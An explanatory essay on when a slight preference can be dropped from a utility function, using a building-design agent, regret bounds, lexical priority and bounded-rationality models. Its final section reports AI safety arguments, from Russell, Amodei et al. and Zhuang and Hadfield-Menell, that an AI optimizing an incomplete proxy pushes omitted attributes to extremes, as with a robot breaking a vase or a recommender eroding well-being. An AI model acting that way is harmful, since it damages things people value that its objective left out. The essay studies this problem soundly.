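# When a very small preference in a utility function can be ignored

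## What it means for a preference to have a small weight

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Outcomes usually differ in several features, and each feature that the utility function counts is called an attribute. For a building, the attributes might be cost, fire safety, daylight and floor space. Some attributes matter much more than others, and a function with dozens of attributes of tiny importance is hard to write down and check. Designers therefore have a reason to delete these attributes if doing so does little harm. Whether it does little harm depends first on what "tiny" means, and the usual ways of saying that an attribute hardly matters don't specify this.

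### An agent that designs buildings

The usual way to combine attributes is to add them up. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, a paper for systems engineers, give the formula for what they describe as the most common model in the field:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is an option's level on attribute i (for example, 150 square metres), vᵢ turns that level into a score, and the attribute's weight wᵢ multiplies that score.

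Take an agent that designs buildings of between 100 and 200 square metres. Put everything it cares about apart from floor space into one term, V, which runs from 0 to 1. Floor space is f, which is 0 for the smallest design and 1 for the largest. The agent's utility function is

U = V + w·f, with w = 0.01.

Going from the smallest building to the largest is then worth one hundredth as much as going from the worst to the best on everything else.

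Additivity is a substantive assumption. Suppose one coin toss yields either a large, good building or a small, poor one, and another yields either a large, poor building or a small, good one. Both gambles offer the same chance of a large building and the same chance of a good one, so an agent with an additive utility function is indifferent between them. A hospital planner might well prefer the first, because extra floor space can hold beds in a well-equipped ward but is useless in a ward without staff. For that planner, floor space has no single weight, so the claim that its weight is small would be true of some buildings and false of others.

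To drop the preference is to set w to zero, so that the agent ranks designs by V alone. U, with floor space included, remains the true utility. V becomes the proxy, the simplified function that the agent in fact optimizes. Regret is the true utility lost by choosing what the proxy ranks best instead of what is truly best:

regret = U(the design with the highest U) − U(the design with the highest V)

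Four designs show how this works.

| Design | Floor space (m²) | f | V | U = V + 0.01f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.8020 |
| B | 190 | 0.90 | 0.795 | 0.8040 |
| C | 195 | 0.95 | 0.791 | 0.8005 |
| D | 200 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.7100 |

The agent builds B if its utility function includes floor space and A if it doesn't. Choosing A gains 0.005 of V but gives up floor space worth 0.007, so the regret is 0.002. Floor space is worth at most 0.01, so the regret cannot exceed 0.01 for any list of designs within this range.

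### A weight means nothing without its range

The figure of 0.01 applies to the range of 100 square metres between the smallest design and the largest, so the agent values each square metre at 0.0001. At that rate, floor space can change utility by at most 0.002 if the agent is choosing among rooms of 90 to 110 square metres, and by as much as 5 if it is choosing among sites of 0 to 50,000 square metres. The second figure is five times the effect of everything else combined if V still runs from 0 to 1. Parnell and Trainor scale weights so that they sum to 1, which gives floor space about 0.2 per cent of the total weight among the rooms and about 83 per cent among the sites, although the agent values a square metre equally in both cases.

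The last figure assumes that the fifty-thousandth square metre is worth as much as the hundredth. If the value of floor space levelled off after the first 1,000 square metres, its contribution would stop at 0.1. But relying on that limit requires knowing that the value levels off, and choices among ordinary rooms would give no evidence either way.

Parnell and Trainor call this kind of weight a swing weight, because one finds it by asking how much an agent gains when an attribute swings from its worst level to its best. They contrast it with an importance weight, which comes from asking only how much someone prefers one attribute to another. They write that importance weights have no mathematical definition. British government guidance on appraising policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, also treats swing weighting as the critical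 element of the method.

The reverse mistake is to keep the weight fixed when the range grows. A weight of 0.01 across sites of 0 to 50,000 square metres implies a rate of 0.0000002 per square metre, one five-hundredth of the original, so the same weight now represents a different preference.

People easily make these mistakes. In von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments (*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, 1993), subjects adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when the range changed. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) compared three ways of eliciting weights and found that the weights people gave as direct statements of importance were insensitive to the range. Parnell and Trainor have seen students say they understand swing weights, then go back to judging by importance when they weigh attributes they think they know. So a designer's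 remark that floor space "hardly matters" is poor evidence about w, because it may be true of the houses the designer had in mind but badly wrong about the sites.

The size of w is meaningful only relative to the rest of the function. The function 100V + f ranks every design exactly as V + 0.01f does, though floor space now has a coefficient of 1. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the general result in *How to Model Lexical Priority*: preferences that obey the standard axioms fix a utility function only up to a positive linear transformation, which means that one may multiply it by any positive number and add any constant. A preference is therefore small when the most it can contribute across the available options is small compared with the differences that the other attributes make. If two designs have almost the same V, a weight of 0.01 may settle the choice between them.

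### Small probabilities and true indifference

A small weight is different from a small probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the utility function and the probability function as separate components of the theory. In a single choice, the two can have the same effect, since a certain gain of 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of a gain of 1 both add 0.01 to expected utility. But new information can change the probability while leaving the weight as it was. A survey of the ground may raise the probability of a collapse from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, but it does not make a square metre more valuable to the agent. An outcome with a small probability may also be a disaster, while a small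 weight over a known range limits how much utility is at stake. Smith defends a rule that allows a decision-maker to disregard outcomes whose risk is low enough, but even if that rule is correct, it does not justify disregarding small weights.

Indifference is a weight of exactly zero. If two designs differ only in that one has 70 more square metres of floor, an indifferent agent has no reason to choose either, while an agent with w = 0.01 chooses the larger one and would give up as much as 0.007 of V to get it. Dropping the preference makes this second agent indifferent, which is different from telling it to leave floor space unchanged. An agent that is indifferent to an attribute may move it to any level, including the worst, if that gains it anything elsewhere.

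### Preferences that only break ties

Some preferences matter only when the options tie on every higher-ranked preference. Philosophers say that the higher consideration has lexical priority over the lower one. Smith traces the term to John Rawls. It refers to alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only for words that share the first. A lexically lower preference has no weight in the sense used so far. Each outcome gets a list of numbers, here (V, f), instead of a single number, and the agent compares the second entries only if the first are equal. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives such lists, with an expected utility in each place, from axioms about preference.

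Of the four designs, a lexical agent builds A, and would still do so if B had a V of 0.7999999. The agent that weighs floor space prefers B to A whenever w is above roughly 0.0071. For any finite list of designs, some positive w is small enough that the two agents agree, but no single positive w makes them agree on every list. The weighing agent also accepts a gamble with a chance p of losing a full unit of V in return for the full swing in floor space, if p is below 0.01, while the lexical agent refuses it at any p above zero.

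Using a single number and giving the higher consideration infinite weight does not have the same effect. Smith gives the example of a doctor who must choose among three medicines that cure a fatal disease but have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If death has infinite disutility, each medicine has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory cannot recommend the third over the first. Lists solve this problem because their first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, which the doctor can compare.

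Suppose that lives take lexical priority over headaches, and that driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers has a 0.00000001 probability of killing someone. With lives as the first entry and headaches as the second, the drive has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home has (0, −1). The first entries differ, so they alone decide the ranking, and staying at home ranks higher no matter how bad the headache is or how many people have one. In Smith's analysis, any positive probability of a death is enough to cancel the moral significance of the headache.

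The same reasoning applies to floor space. The expected V of a design depends on ground conditions, prices, weather and much else, so two designs will almost never have exactly the same expected V. Even if they did, the agent could usually find some further calculation or precaution with a minute chance of raising V, and it would rank that above any amount of floor space. Under uncertainty, a lexically lower preference therefore affects almost no choices, and using floor space only as a tie-breaker is close to ignoring it.

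Michael Huemer, in *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, argues that no rule for how much risk of violating the higher principle is acceptable will work, including one that ignores very small risks. If any risk rules an action out, nobody may do anything, since there is always some risk. If only certainty rules it out, the principle never applies. If the threshold is somewhere in between, the verdict depends on whether one judges actions separately or together. Suppose a court may convict whenever the chance of innocence is at most 5 per cent, and two defendants each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The rule allows each conviction, but the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is 7.84 per cent, so it forbids convicting both when the two convictions are judged together. The objection is serious for a moral theory that claims to be exact, though it has less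 force against a rule of thumb for engineers.

Engineers do use such rules. The argument that ties never occur assumes an agent that can distinguish expected values however close they are, and an agent with only coarse estimates of V will find ties fairly often. Designers can also build the coarseness in. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), on agents that learn from several ranked reward signals, defines a version with a tolerance. The agent keeps every available policy (rule for acting) whose expected first reward is within a set amount of the best, then chooses among these by the second reward. With a tolerance of 0.01, the building agent keeps A, B and C and then builds C, which has the most floor space of the three but a lower true utility than A. Under this rule, floor space decides the choice among options within the tolerance and has no effect outside it,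 whereas a weight sets the same rate of exchange throughout.

### Whose loss

So far, the agent has been simplifying its own utility function. Regret, measured with U, shows whether the agent loses much by its own standards. The agent also still has the full function, so it can ignore floor space when choosing among rooms and include it again when choosing among sites.

A designer who builds an agent faces a second question. Here the designer has the preference for floor space, but the agent's utility function is V from the start, perhaps because the designer judged the omission harmless or because nobody thought of it. The formula for regret is the same, with the designer's utility in place of U. The agent loses nothing by its own utility function, so it has no reason to look for the error or correct it. The designer also cannot control the range of floor space once the agent has options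 the designer did not foresee. If the designer judged floor space by ordinary houses and the agent goes on to plan sites, a preference that seemed to be worth 0.01 is worth up to 5. The answer to the first question can be "hardly anything" while the answer to the second is "a great deal", and some of the disagreement about small preferences comes from confusing the two questions.

There are three positions on what to do with a very small preference. The first is to drop it, because the agent will usually make the same choice without it and will lose little when the choice differs. The second is to refuse to drop it, because an agent that optimizes hard may push an attribute left out of its utility function to the worst available value. The third is to keep it because even a slight preference can decide between options that are otherwise nearly equal, and satisfying it may require giving up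 very little else.

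## The case for dropping it: the choice stays the same or the loss is small

Decision analysts help people choose among options that differ in many attributes, and much of their work is shortening the list of attributes. Economists who study bounded rationality, the behaviour of agents with limited time and attention, think any sensible agent does the same. Both would usually drop a preference as slight as w = 0.01, and a few lines of algebra using w and two other quantities explain why. R is the difference between the highest and lowest f among the designs on offer, and the decision gap g is the difference in V between the two designs with the highest V.

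### Comparing the gap with what floor space can add

Design A from the earlier table has a V of 0.80 and an f of 0.2. Suppose its only rival is a new design, E, with a V of 0.75 and an f of 0.9. E offers 70 more square metres, worth 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 to the agent, but A leads by 0.05 on everything else. The agent builds A whether or not its utility function includes floor space. In general, dropping the preference leaves the choice unchanged whenever

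g > w·R

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If A had both the higher V and the larger floor, the agent would choose A however small the gap was.

If we add design F, with a V of 0.797 and an f of 0.9, R is still 0.7 but the gap falls to 0.003, so the condition fails.

| Design | V | f | U = V + 0.01f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.2 | 0.802 |
| E | 0.750 | 0.9 | 0.759 |
| F | 0.797 | 0.9 | 0.806 |

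The agent builds F if it counts floor space and A if it doesn't. Its regret is 0.004, which is below w·R = 0.007, and regret can never exceed w·R. To see this, call the design with the highest V p and the design with the highest U t. Then

regret = w·(f of t − f of p) − (V of p − V of t)

The first term is at most w·R. If p and t are different designs, the second term is at least g, so

regret ≤ w·R − g

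For A and F this gives 0.007 − 0.003 = 0.004, which is the exact loss, because F has as much floor space as any design on the list and A has the least. If g is larger than w·R, the right-hand side is negative. Regret cannot be negative, so p and t must be the same design, and the choice doesn't change. An agent that doesn't know g can still use the looser bound of w·R.

The bound also holds for utility functions that aren't additive. If h is U − V, the same argument limits regret to the largest h on the list minus the smallest. So the bound covers the hospital planner who values extra space only in a ward with staff, provided that someone can put a limit on h. It also covers gambles, since the expected value of h cannot lie outside the range of values that h can take.

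A rough calculation suggests that a small weight seldom changes a choice between two options. Suppose that two designs have independent random values of V and f, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their V scores are within 0.01 of each other in about 2 per cent of pairs. In most of those, floor space either favours the design with the higher V or favours the other by too little to change the choice. The choice changes in about one in 300 of all pairs, and the average loss over all pairs is w²/12, or about 0.000008.

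The preference is more likely to change the choice when the list of designs is longer. Among 999 designs drawn in this way, the average gap between the best V and the second best is 0.001, so an agent that compares hundreds of designs will often find a gap smaller than w·R. That agent's choice may well change, so the argument for dropping the preference has to be that the loss is small.

### Choosing a size freely

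The loss is usually much smaller than w·R if the agent can set floor space at any level and V varies smoothly with it. Let x be floor space on the same scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that everything else is best at some size x₀ and gets worse on either side:

V = 1 − (k/2)(x − x₀)²

Here k measures how sharply V falls away from its peak. With k = 1 and x₀ = 0.5, V is highest for a building of 150 square metres, and a building of 200 square metres has a V of 0.875.

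The true utility is U = V + w·x. Its slope is −k(x − x₀) + w, which is zero at

x = x₀ + w/k

An agent without the preference builds at x₀, so it misses the true optimum by w/k. Moving to the true optimum would add w × w/k = w²/k in floor space and cost (k/2)(w/k)² = w²/(2k) in V. The difference is what the agent loses:

regret = w²/k − w²/(2k) = w²/(2k)

For w = 0.01 and k = 1, the truly best building has 151 square metres instead of 150, and the regret is 0.00005. The general bound, with R = 1, allows a loss 200 times as large.

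The loss is so small because V is almost flat near its peak. A weaker preference moves the optimum a shorter distance, and each unit of that distance also reduces utility by less, so the loss shrinks with the square of the weight. Cutting w to a tenth cuts the loss to a hundredth. Economists call such losses second-order. Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), treats the point as well known, credits it to George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985), and describes it as a consequence of the envelope theorem, which implies that adjusting a choice after a small change in circumstances adds almost nothing to the best attainable utility. Akerlof and Yellen use the term "near-rational" for behaviour that falls only slightly short of the best.

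The size of the loss depends on the shape of V, however. If V hardly depends on floor space, so that k is only 0.02, the optimum moves by half the range, to 200 square metres, and the loss rises to 0.0025. If V has a sharp peak, there may be no loss. Suppose a planning limit lowers V by 0.0005 for each square metre above x₀. The preference adds only 0.0001 per square metre, so the agent stays at x₀ with or without it.

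### Keeping a preference has costs too

Dropping floor space simplifies the utility function at a small loss, and it can also prevent a larger one. A designer who keeps the preference has to put a number on it, and a wrong number can do more harm than leaving the preference out.

Suppose the true weight is w but the designer enters v. By the same reasoning, regret is at most |v − w|·R, and in the smooth case it is (v − w)²/(2k). If the true weight is 0.01 and the designer enters 0.05, the bound is 0.04 over the full range and the smooth loss is 0.0008, 16 times the loss from leaving floor space out. In the smooth case, keeping the preference is better than dropping it only if the entered weight is between zero and twice the true weight. People adjust their stated weights too little when the range changes, so an error of that size is quite possible for an attribute that matters very little.

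Long lists of objectives make such errors more likely. An objective here is an attribute together with the direction in which the decision-maker wants it to go. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, a paper about environmental decisions, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues explain how the lists get long. Stakeholders describe their own fields in detail, ecologists and engineers want all their indicators included, and some participants propose objectives because they expect them to favour an option they already prefer. Past a certain point, more detail can draw attention away from the most important objectives and increase biases in the weights. Earlier experiments found a splitting bias, in which dividing one objective into two can raise its total weight even though the information is the same. Somebody who lists floor space, storage and corridor width separately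 may therefore give size more influence than they meant to. Marttunen and colleagues add that shorter lists make it less likely that minor objectives will override the important ones.

The extra work of including the preference considerably strengthens the case for dropping it when people have to supply the weights. This work matters less when the designer already knows w accurately and a computer does the arithmetic, because one more term then takes almost no effort.

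### The test of importance

Decision analysts were looking for ways to get a short list of attributes well before anyone studied these biases in detail. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969) described a hierarchical procedure for listing the relevant attributes, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. In 1975, Raiffa and Keeney circulated the manuscript of their textbook on choices with several objectives, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

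The textbook uses the test of importance to decide what to leave out. Before adding an objective, the decision-maker considers whether the best course of action could change without it. If it could, the objective is included; otherwise, there is sufficient reason to leave it out. This test is the decision-gap condition in words, and floor space fails it when A and E are the only designs.

Keeney and Raiffa warn that several objectives may each fail the test and still matter together. If A leads a rival by 0.02 and the rival is better on three minor attributes worth 0.007 each, none of the three can change the choice alone, but together they add 0.021, enough to change it. An analyst who tests them one at a time, each time assuming that the other two don't count, will wrongly delete all three.

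The test also requires information about the designs' floor space, which the analyst may not have, and avoiding the work of gathering it is one reason for deleting the attribute. But an upper limit on R is enough. If every design must fit a plot that allows at most 200 square metres, floor space contributes at most 0.01, and the analyst doesn't need to measure each design.

Marttunen and colleagues deal with the problem by testing at more than one stage. Their relevancy analysis uses a questionnaire to screen out the least relevant objectives before anyone assesses the options in detail, and the analyst can repeat it once the options' effects have been predicted. Analysts usually test at the end how sensitive the result is to the weights, but Marttunen and colleagues propose also testing this earlier, to help decide which objectives to exclude.

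The evidence for these methods is limited. Marttunen and colleagues applied them retrospectively to data from two environmental cases, without the original stakeholders. The results show that the methods can identify candidates for deletion, but not whether the people concerned would have accepted the shorter lists. The paper lists loss of important information and stakeholders' refusal to accept an exclusion among the possible disadvantages. In some cases, it recommends keeping a technically irrelevant objective so that stakeholders can easily see that the analysts considered it.

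### Making the options equal before deleting

A decision-maker can also drop an attribute without any loss. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe how in *Even swaps* (1998), an article for managers. The decision-maker changes an option's level on one attribute and makes a compensating change on another, so that the revised option is exactly as good as the original. Once all the options are equal on an attribute, it no longer helps distinguish them, and the decision-maker drops it. In the article's example of choosing an office, the decision-maker drops office size only after making the offices equal on it.

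To compare designs A and F by this method, the decision-maker imagines enlarging A until its f rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the same as F's, and works out how much V they would give up in exchange. With f weighted at 0.01, they would give up 0.007. The revised A has a V of 0.793, and its U is still 0.802. Both designs now have the same floor space, so only V matters. F has the higher V, at 0.797, so it is the better choice, as it is under the full utility function.

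Striking out floor space without the swap would have left 0.800 against 0.797, and A would have won. The article therefore supports dropping floor space only after adjusting the remaining scores for it, which is more cautious than setting its weight to zero. The decision-maker still has to judge what 70 square metres are worth, but needs to value only the particular differences among these options rather than find a weight that holds everywhere.

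### When attention has a price

Gabaix replaces the analyst's judgement with a formula. He notes that thousands of considerations bear on almost any decision. A consumer deciding how much to spend could consider their income, but also interest rates in Hungary or the state of the Amazonian forest. His model, the sparse max, describes an agent that considers only a few of these variables.

The agent gives each variable xᵢ an amount of attention mᵢ between 0 and 1 and acts as if the variable's value were mᵢxᵢ. Attention has a cost, which in the version that Gabaix recommends for most purposes is κ times mᵢ. The agent first chooses how much attention to give each variable, weighing the expected loss of utility from inattention against the cost. It then chooses the best action in its simplified picture of the world. If the variables are uncorrelated, the agent ignores xᵢ entirely when

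σᵢ · |∂a/∂xᵢ| ≤ √(κ / |uₐₐ|)

On the left, σᵢ is the typical size of the variable and ∂a/∂xᵢ is how far the best action moves when the variable changes by one unit, so their product is the typical change in the action. On the right, uₐₐ is the curvature of utility around the best action. The agent ignores anything that would move its action only a little, and it tolerates larger errors when attention takes more effort or when utility is flat near the peak.

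Suppose an agent chooses building sizes for many clients whose weights on floor space vary around zero, with a typical magnitude of 0.01. In the smooth case, the best building size moves by 1/k for each unit of weight, and the curvature is k. With k = 1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is √κ, so the agent ignores a client's taste for floor space if κ is at least 0.0001. This threshold is twice the 0.00005 loss from ignoring the preference, because the agent can add attention in small amounts and the first is the most valuable. If attention to a variable instead carried a single fixed penalty, the agent would ignore the preference whenever that penalty exceeded 0.00005.

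Slightly above the threshold, the agent's attention is partial. At κ = 0.00004, it sets m to 0.6 and treats a client's weight of 0.01 as 0.006.

The formula also limits how many variables the agent considers. In Gabaix's leading example, where the curvature is 1, every variable the agent attends to must contribute at least κ to the variance of the ideal action. If that variance is 1 and κ is 0.01, the agent attends to at most 100 variables, even if 10,000 are relevant.

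Ignoring a variable in this model is different from setting its weight to zero, because the agent replaces the variable with a default value, typically the average. A shopper who doesn't look at the price of bread assumes the usual price, not that bread is free. If clients on average wanted a little more floor space, the agent would give every client that average amount and ignore only individual differences. Gabaix's result therefore justifies deleting a preference only if zero is a sensible default for it. His simple formula also assumes that the variables are uncorrelated. In the general version, the loss includes a term for each pair of variables, so two that are negligible alone may deserve attention if they are correlated.

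Even when the loss is small, the agent may behave differently. When prices move away from their usual level, Gabaix's inattentive consumer buys different amounts from a fully attentive one. The difference in purchases is roughly proportional to the price change, but the difference in utility is only second-order. If all prices and the consumer's budget rise by 10 per cent, the consumer can afford the same goods as before, but one who notices some price rises more than others will buy a different basket. An agent that builds A instead of F loses only 0.004, but its building is 70 square metres smaller.

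The evidence that people behave like this is mostly qualitative. Gabaix cites one study in which people took only 35 per cent of a tax into account and another in which car buyers gave fuel prices 72 per cent of their proper weight, though a third, also of car buyers, couldn't rule out full attention. He acknowledges that no experiment has established the exact form of his attention function. Taxes and fuel can also be a sizeable part of what a buyer pays, so the fact that people neglect something is weak evidence that it was safe to neglect.

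### Limits on the range and the list of options

All these results depend on a limit on what floor space can contribute. Among the sites of up to 50,000 square metres, the regret bound rises to 5, which is too high to be useful. The second-order formula is even more limited because it relies on the shape of utility near x₀, and it can fail badly for an attribute whose value collapses beyond some point.

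They also depend on the list of options. An analyst who tested floor space against A and E would have been right to delete it, but the agent would then have lost 0.004 when F became available. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test whenever the list changes. Gabaix's agent does this automatically, because it chooses what to attend to anew for each problem. *Behavioral Macroeconomics Via Sparse Dynamic Programming* (2023) extends the model to choices over time. The agent at first pays little attention to retirement and saves too little, then saves progressively more late in life. So even an agent that can revise its attention may do so late, and it cannot do so at all if its designer has permanently set the weight to zero.

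No one can test an objective that was never listed. In experiments on hypothetical personal decisions, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008, *Generating Objectives*) found that people have difficulty recognising their own objectives without help. Marttunen and colleagues contrast this with public decisions, where an experienced facilitator gathers the concerns of many groups and the list tends to become too long. The case for dropping a preference applies to an attribute that someone has identified, measured at least roughly and found to be minor, not to one that a designer overlooked.

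### Small losses for the agent, large effects on others

A choice that barely lowers the agent's own utility may affect other people a great deal. Akerlof and Yellen's work on near-rationality is best known for this result. In their models, some firms don't fully adjust their prices or wages after a change in the money supply. Each firm loses very little, because its profit is nearly flat around the best price, but the effect on output and employment is much larger.

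A firm's loss from setting the wrong price is proportional to the square of its error, while the effect on the average price is proportional to the error itself. As an invented example, suppose that firms ought to cut their prices by 5 per cent, and that a firm's profit has the same shape as V, with a maximum of 1 and k = 1. A firm that leaves its price alone loses (0.05)²/2 = 0.00125, or about an eighth of 1 per cent of its profit. If half the firms do this and the others cut their prices in full, the average price falls by only 2.5 per cent.

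*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the result to competitive markets. In a fully classical economy, a change in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms instead hire and produce more whenever demand rises, each loses little, but changes in demand can then cause fluctuations in the whole economy.

The same thing can happen with a single building. In the smooth case with w = 0.01 and k = 1, the agent that ignores floor space builds 150 square metres instead of 151 and loses 0.00005. If a future tenant's utility rises by 1 between the smallest building and the largest, the missing square metre lowers it by 0.01, 200 times the agent's loss. An agent deciding by its own regret would still be right to drop the preference, but a designer who cares about the tenant would have to calculate the loss using the weight the tenant gives floor space.

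## The case against dropping it: an omitted attribute is pushed to its worst value

In the smooth example, an agent that ignored floor space still built 150 square metres, but only because V, the value of the other attributes, was highest at that size. Suppose instead that every square metre left out frees money for better materials, so that V keeps rising as f falls. An agent with w = 0.01 gives up the full range of floor space only if V rises by more than 0.01, whereas an agent with w = 0 gives it up for a gain of 0.000001 and would do the same if f measured something far more valuable.

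### The worry about unconstrained variables

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to a discussion on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes over n variables with an objective that depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and not what he wanted.

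*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a more everyday example. A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, so the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

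These arguments are informal, and Russell only claimed that the problem occurs "often". The robot breaks a vase in its path but has no reason to look for others to break. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that Russell's claim is not obviously true. The claim is likely to hold if optimization brings the k variables to values that would never occur naturally, but it may not if they only need to take "plausible" values. The post still counts minimizing variance, which sounds modest, as dangerous optimization.

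*Edge instantiation*, an entry on AI alignment in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, explains that these extremes arise because the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the edge of what is possible. A system that maximizes the number of smiles makes each one as small as it can, presumably because the material for one large smile could make several small ones. The omitted attribute, size, competes with the number of smiles for limited material. A mathematical model of this kind of competition can show when an omission does harm.

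### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent that can change them. The designer's true utility function, U, is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The rise can be of any size, so an attribute may have any positive weight, however small. A second function, C, measures the resources that each state of the world uses, and it also rises with every attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a lower bound.

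The designer cannot write down all L attributes, so the agent gets a proxy that includes only J of them and rises with each one. The agent then changes the world gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumption about the agent's path is that the proxy score eventually gets as high as the available resources allow, or grows without limit.

According to their Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose that the world has settled but floor space, which the proxy omits, is still above its lower bound. The agent could remove a little floor space and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy score. So the agent had not reached the highest score, which contradicts the assumption that the world had settled.

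This proof doesn't use the true utility function, so if the proxy leaves out floor space, a true weight of 100 on it would protect it no better than a weight of 0.01. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not even be suboptimal.

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition for harm. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, the condition is that for every level of true utility u, however low, the states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and have a true utility of at least u form a compact set. This means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.

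The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, fully optimizing the proxy brings true utility down to u or less whenever that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

The proof that the condition leads to harm uses the same exchange as Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those with a true utility of at least u. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum in that state, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a true utility of at least u, so an agent that reaches the highest possible proxy score must end up below u.

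Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and eventually falls below its starting point. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

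Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to 14.14, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0.

But the omitted attributes in this example matter as much as those in the proxy. If diversity and well-being each had a weight of 0.01, the highest possible total would be 14.1428, and the system would reach 14.1421. It would still push both attributes to 0, but the regret would be 0.0007 instead of 5.86. The system also wouldn't increase the loss by pushing either attribute below 0, because negative scores would increase the sum of squares and so use up resources instead of freeing them.

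### How far the attribute can fall

A small weight can make the damage negligible if the attribute cannot fall far. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20 and neither attribute can fall below 0. The agent maximizes x alone, as a proxy. If both attributes count equally, the best feasible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, but the agent ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, and slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4.

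If beauty has a weight of 0.01, true utility is x + 0.01y, and the best state is x = 4.25 and y = 0. The agent ends up in that state anyway, so leaving beauty out loses no utility. The same is true for any weight up to 1/19, or about 0.053.

The result changes if y can fall below 0. The agent keeps lowering y for smaller and smaller gains in x, which can never exceed 4.33. The regret reaches 1 when the lower bound of y is about −104 with a weight of 0.01, about −10.5 with a weight of 0.1, and 1.55 with equal weights. With a smaller weight, the attribute must fall further before the damage reaches a given size, but the weight doesn't limit the damage.

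This depends on the exchange becoming less favourable. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 5, the agent could always trade one unit of beauty for one unit of happiness, and each trade would raise true utility by 0.99, so the designer would want the agent to continue indefinitely. Neth uses a similar case to show how the compactness condition can fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if U and C are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, every additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources never rises and approaches zero as the attribute grows. Multiplying one attribute's term in U by a small positive weight preserves these conditions, so Theorem 2 applies however small the preference for that attribute is.

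### Small where someone measured it

A fall of more than 100 units may sound far-fetched, but an attribute can also become very valuable over a short distance when it gets scarce. Suppose that an agent splits a budget of 1 between a factory's output and its floor space. If s is the share that goes to floor space, the designer's true utility is

U = (1 − s) − 0.01/s

The first term is output. The second is the harm from crowding, which is slight in a spacious factory and grows rapidly as s approaches zero.

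| Floor space s | Output (the proxy) | Crowding term | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.02 | 0.480 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | −0.10 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | −0.50 | 0.480 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | −1.00 | −0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −10.00 | −9.001 |

The slope of U is −1 + 0.01/s², which is zero at s = 0.1, so the best attainable utility is 0.8. An agent that ignores floor space maximizes 1 − s and makes s as small as it can. If the lowest possible value is 0.001, true utility is about −9 and the regret is about 9.8. Reducing s from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the agent's output by only 0.009 but lowers the designer's true utility by about 9.

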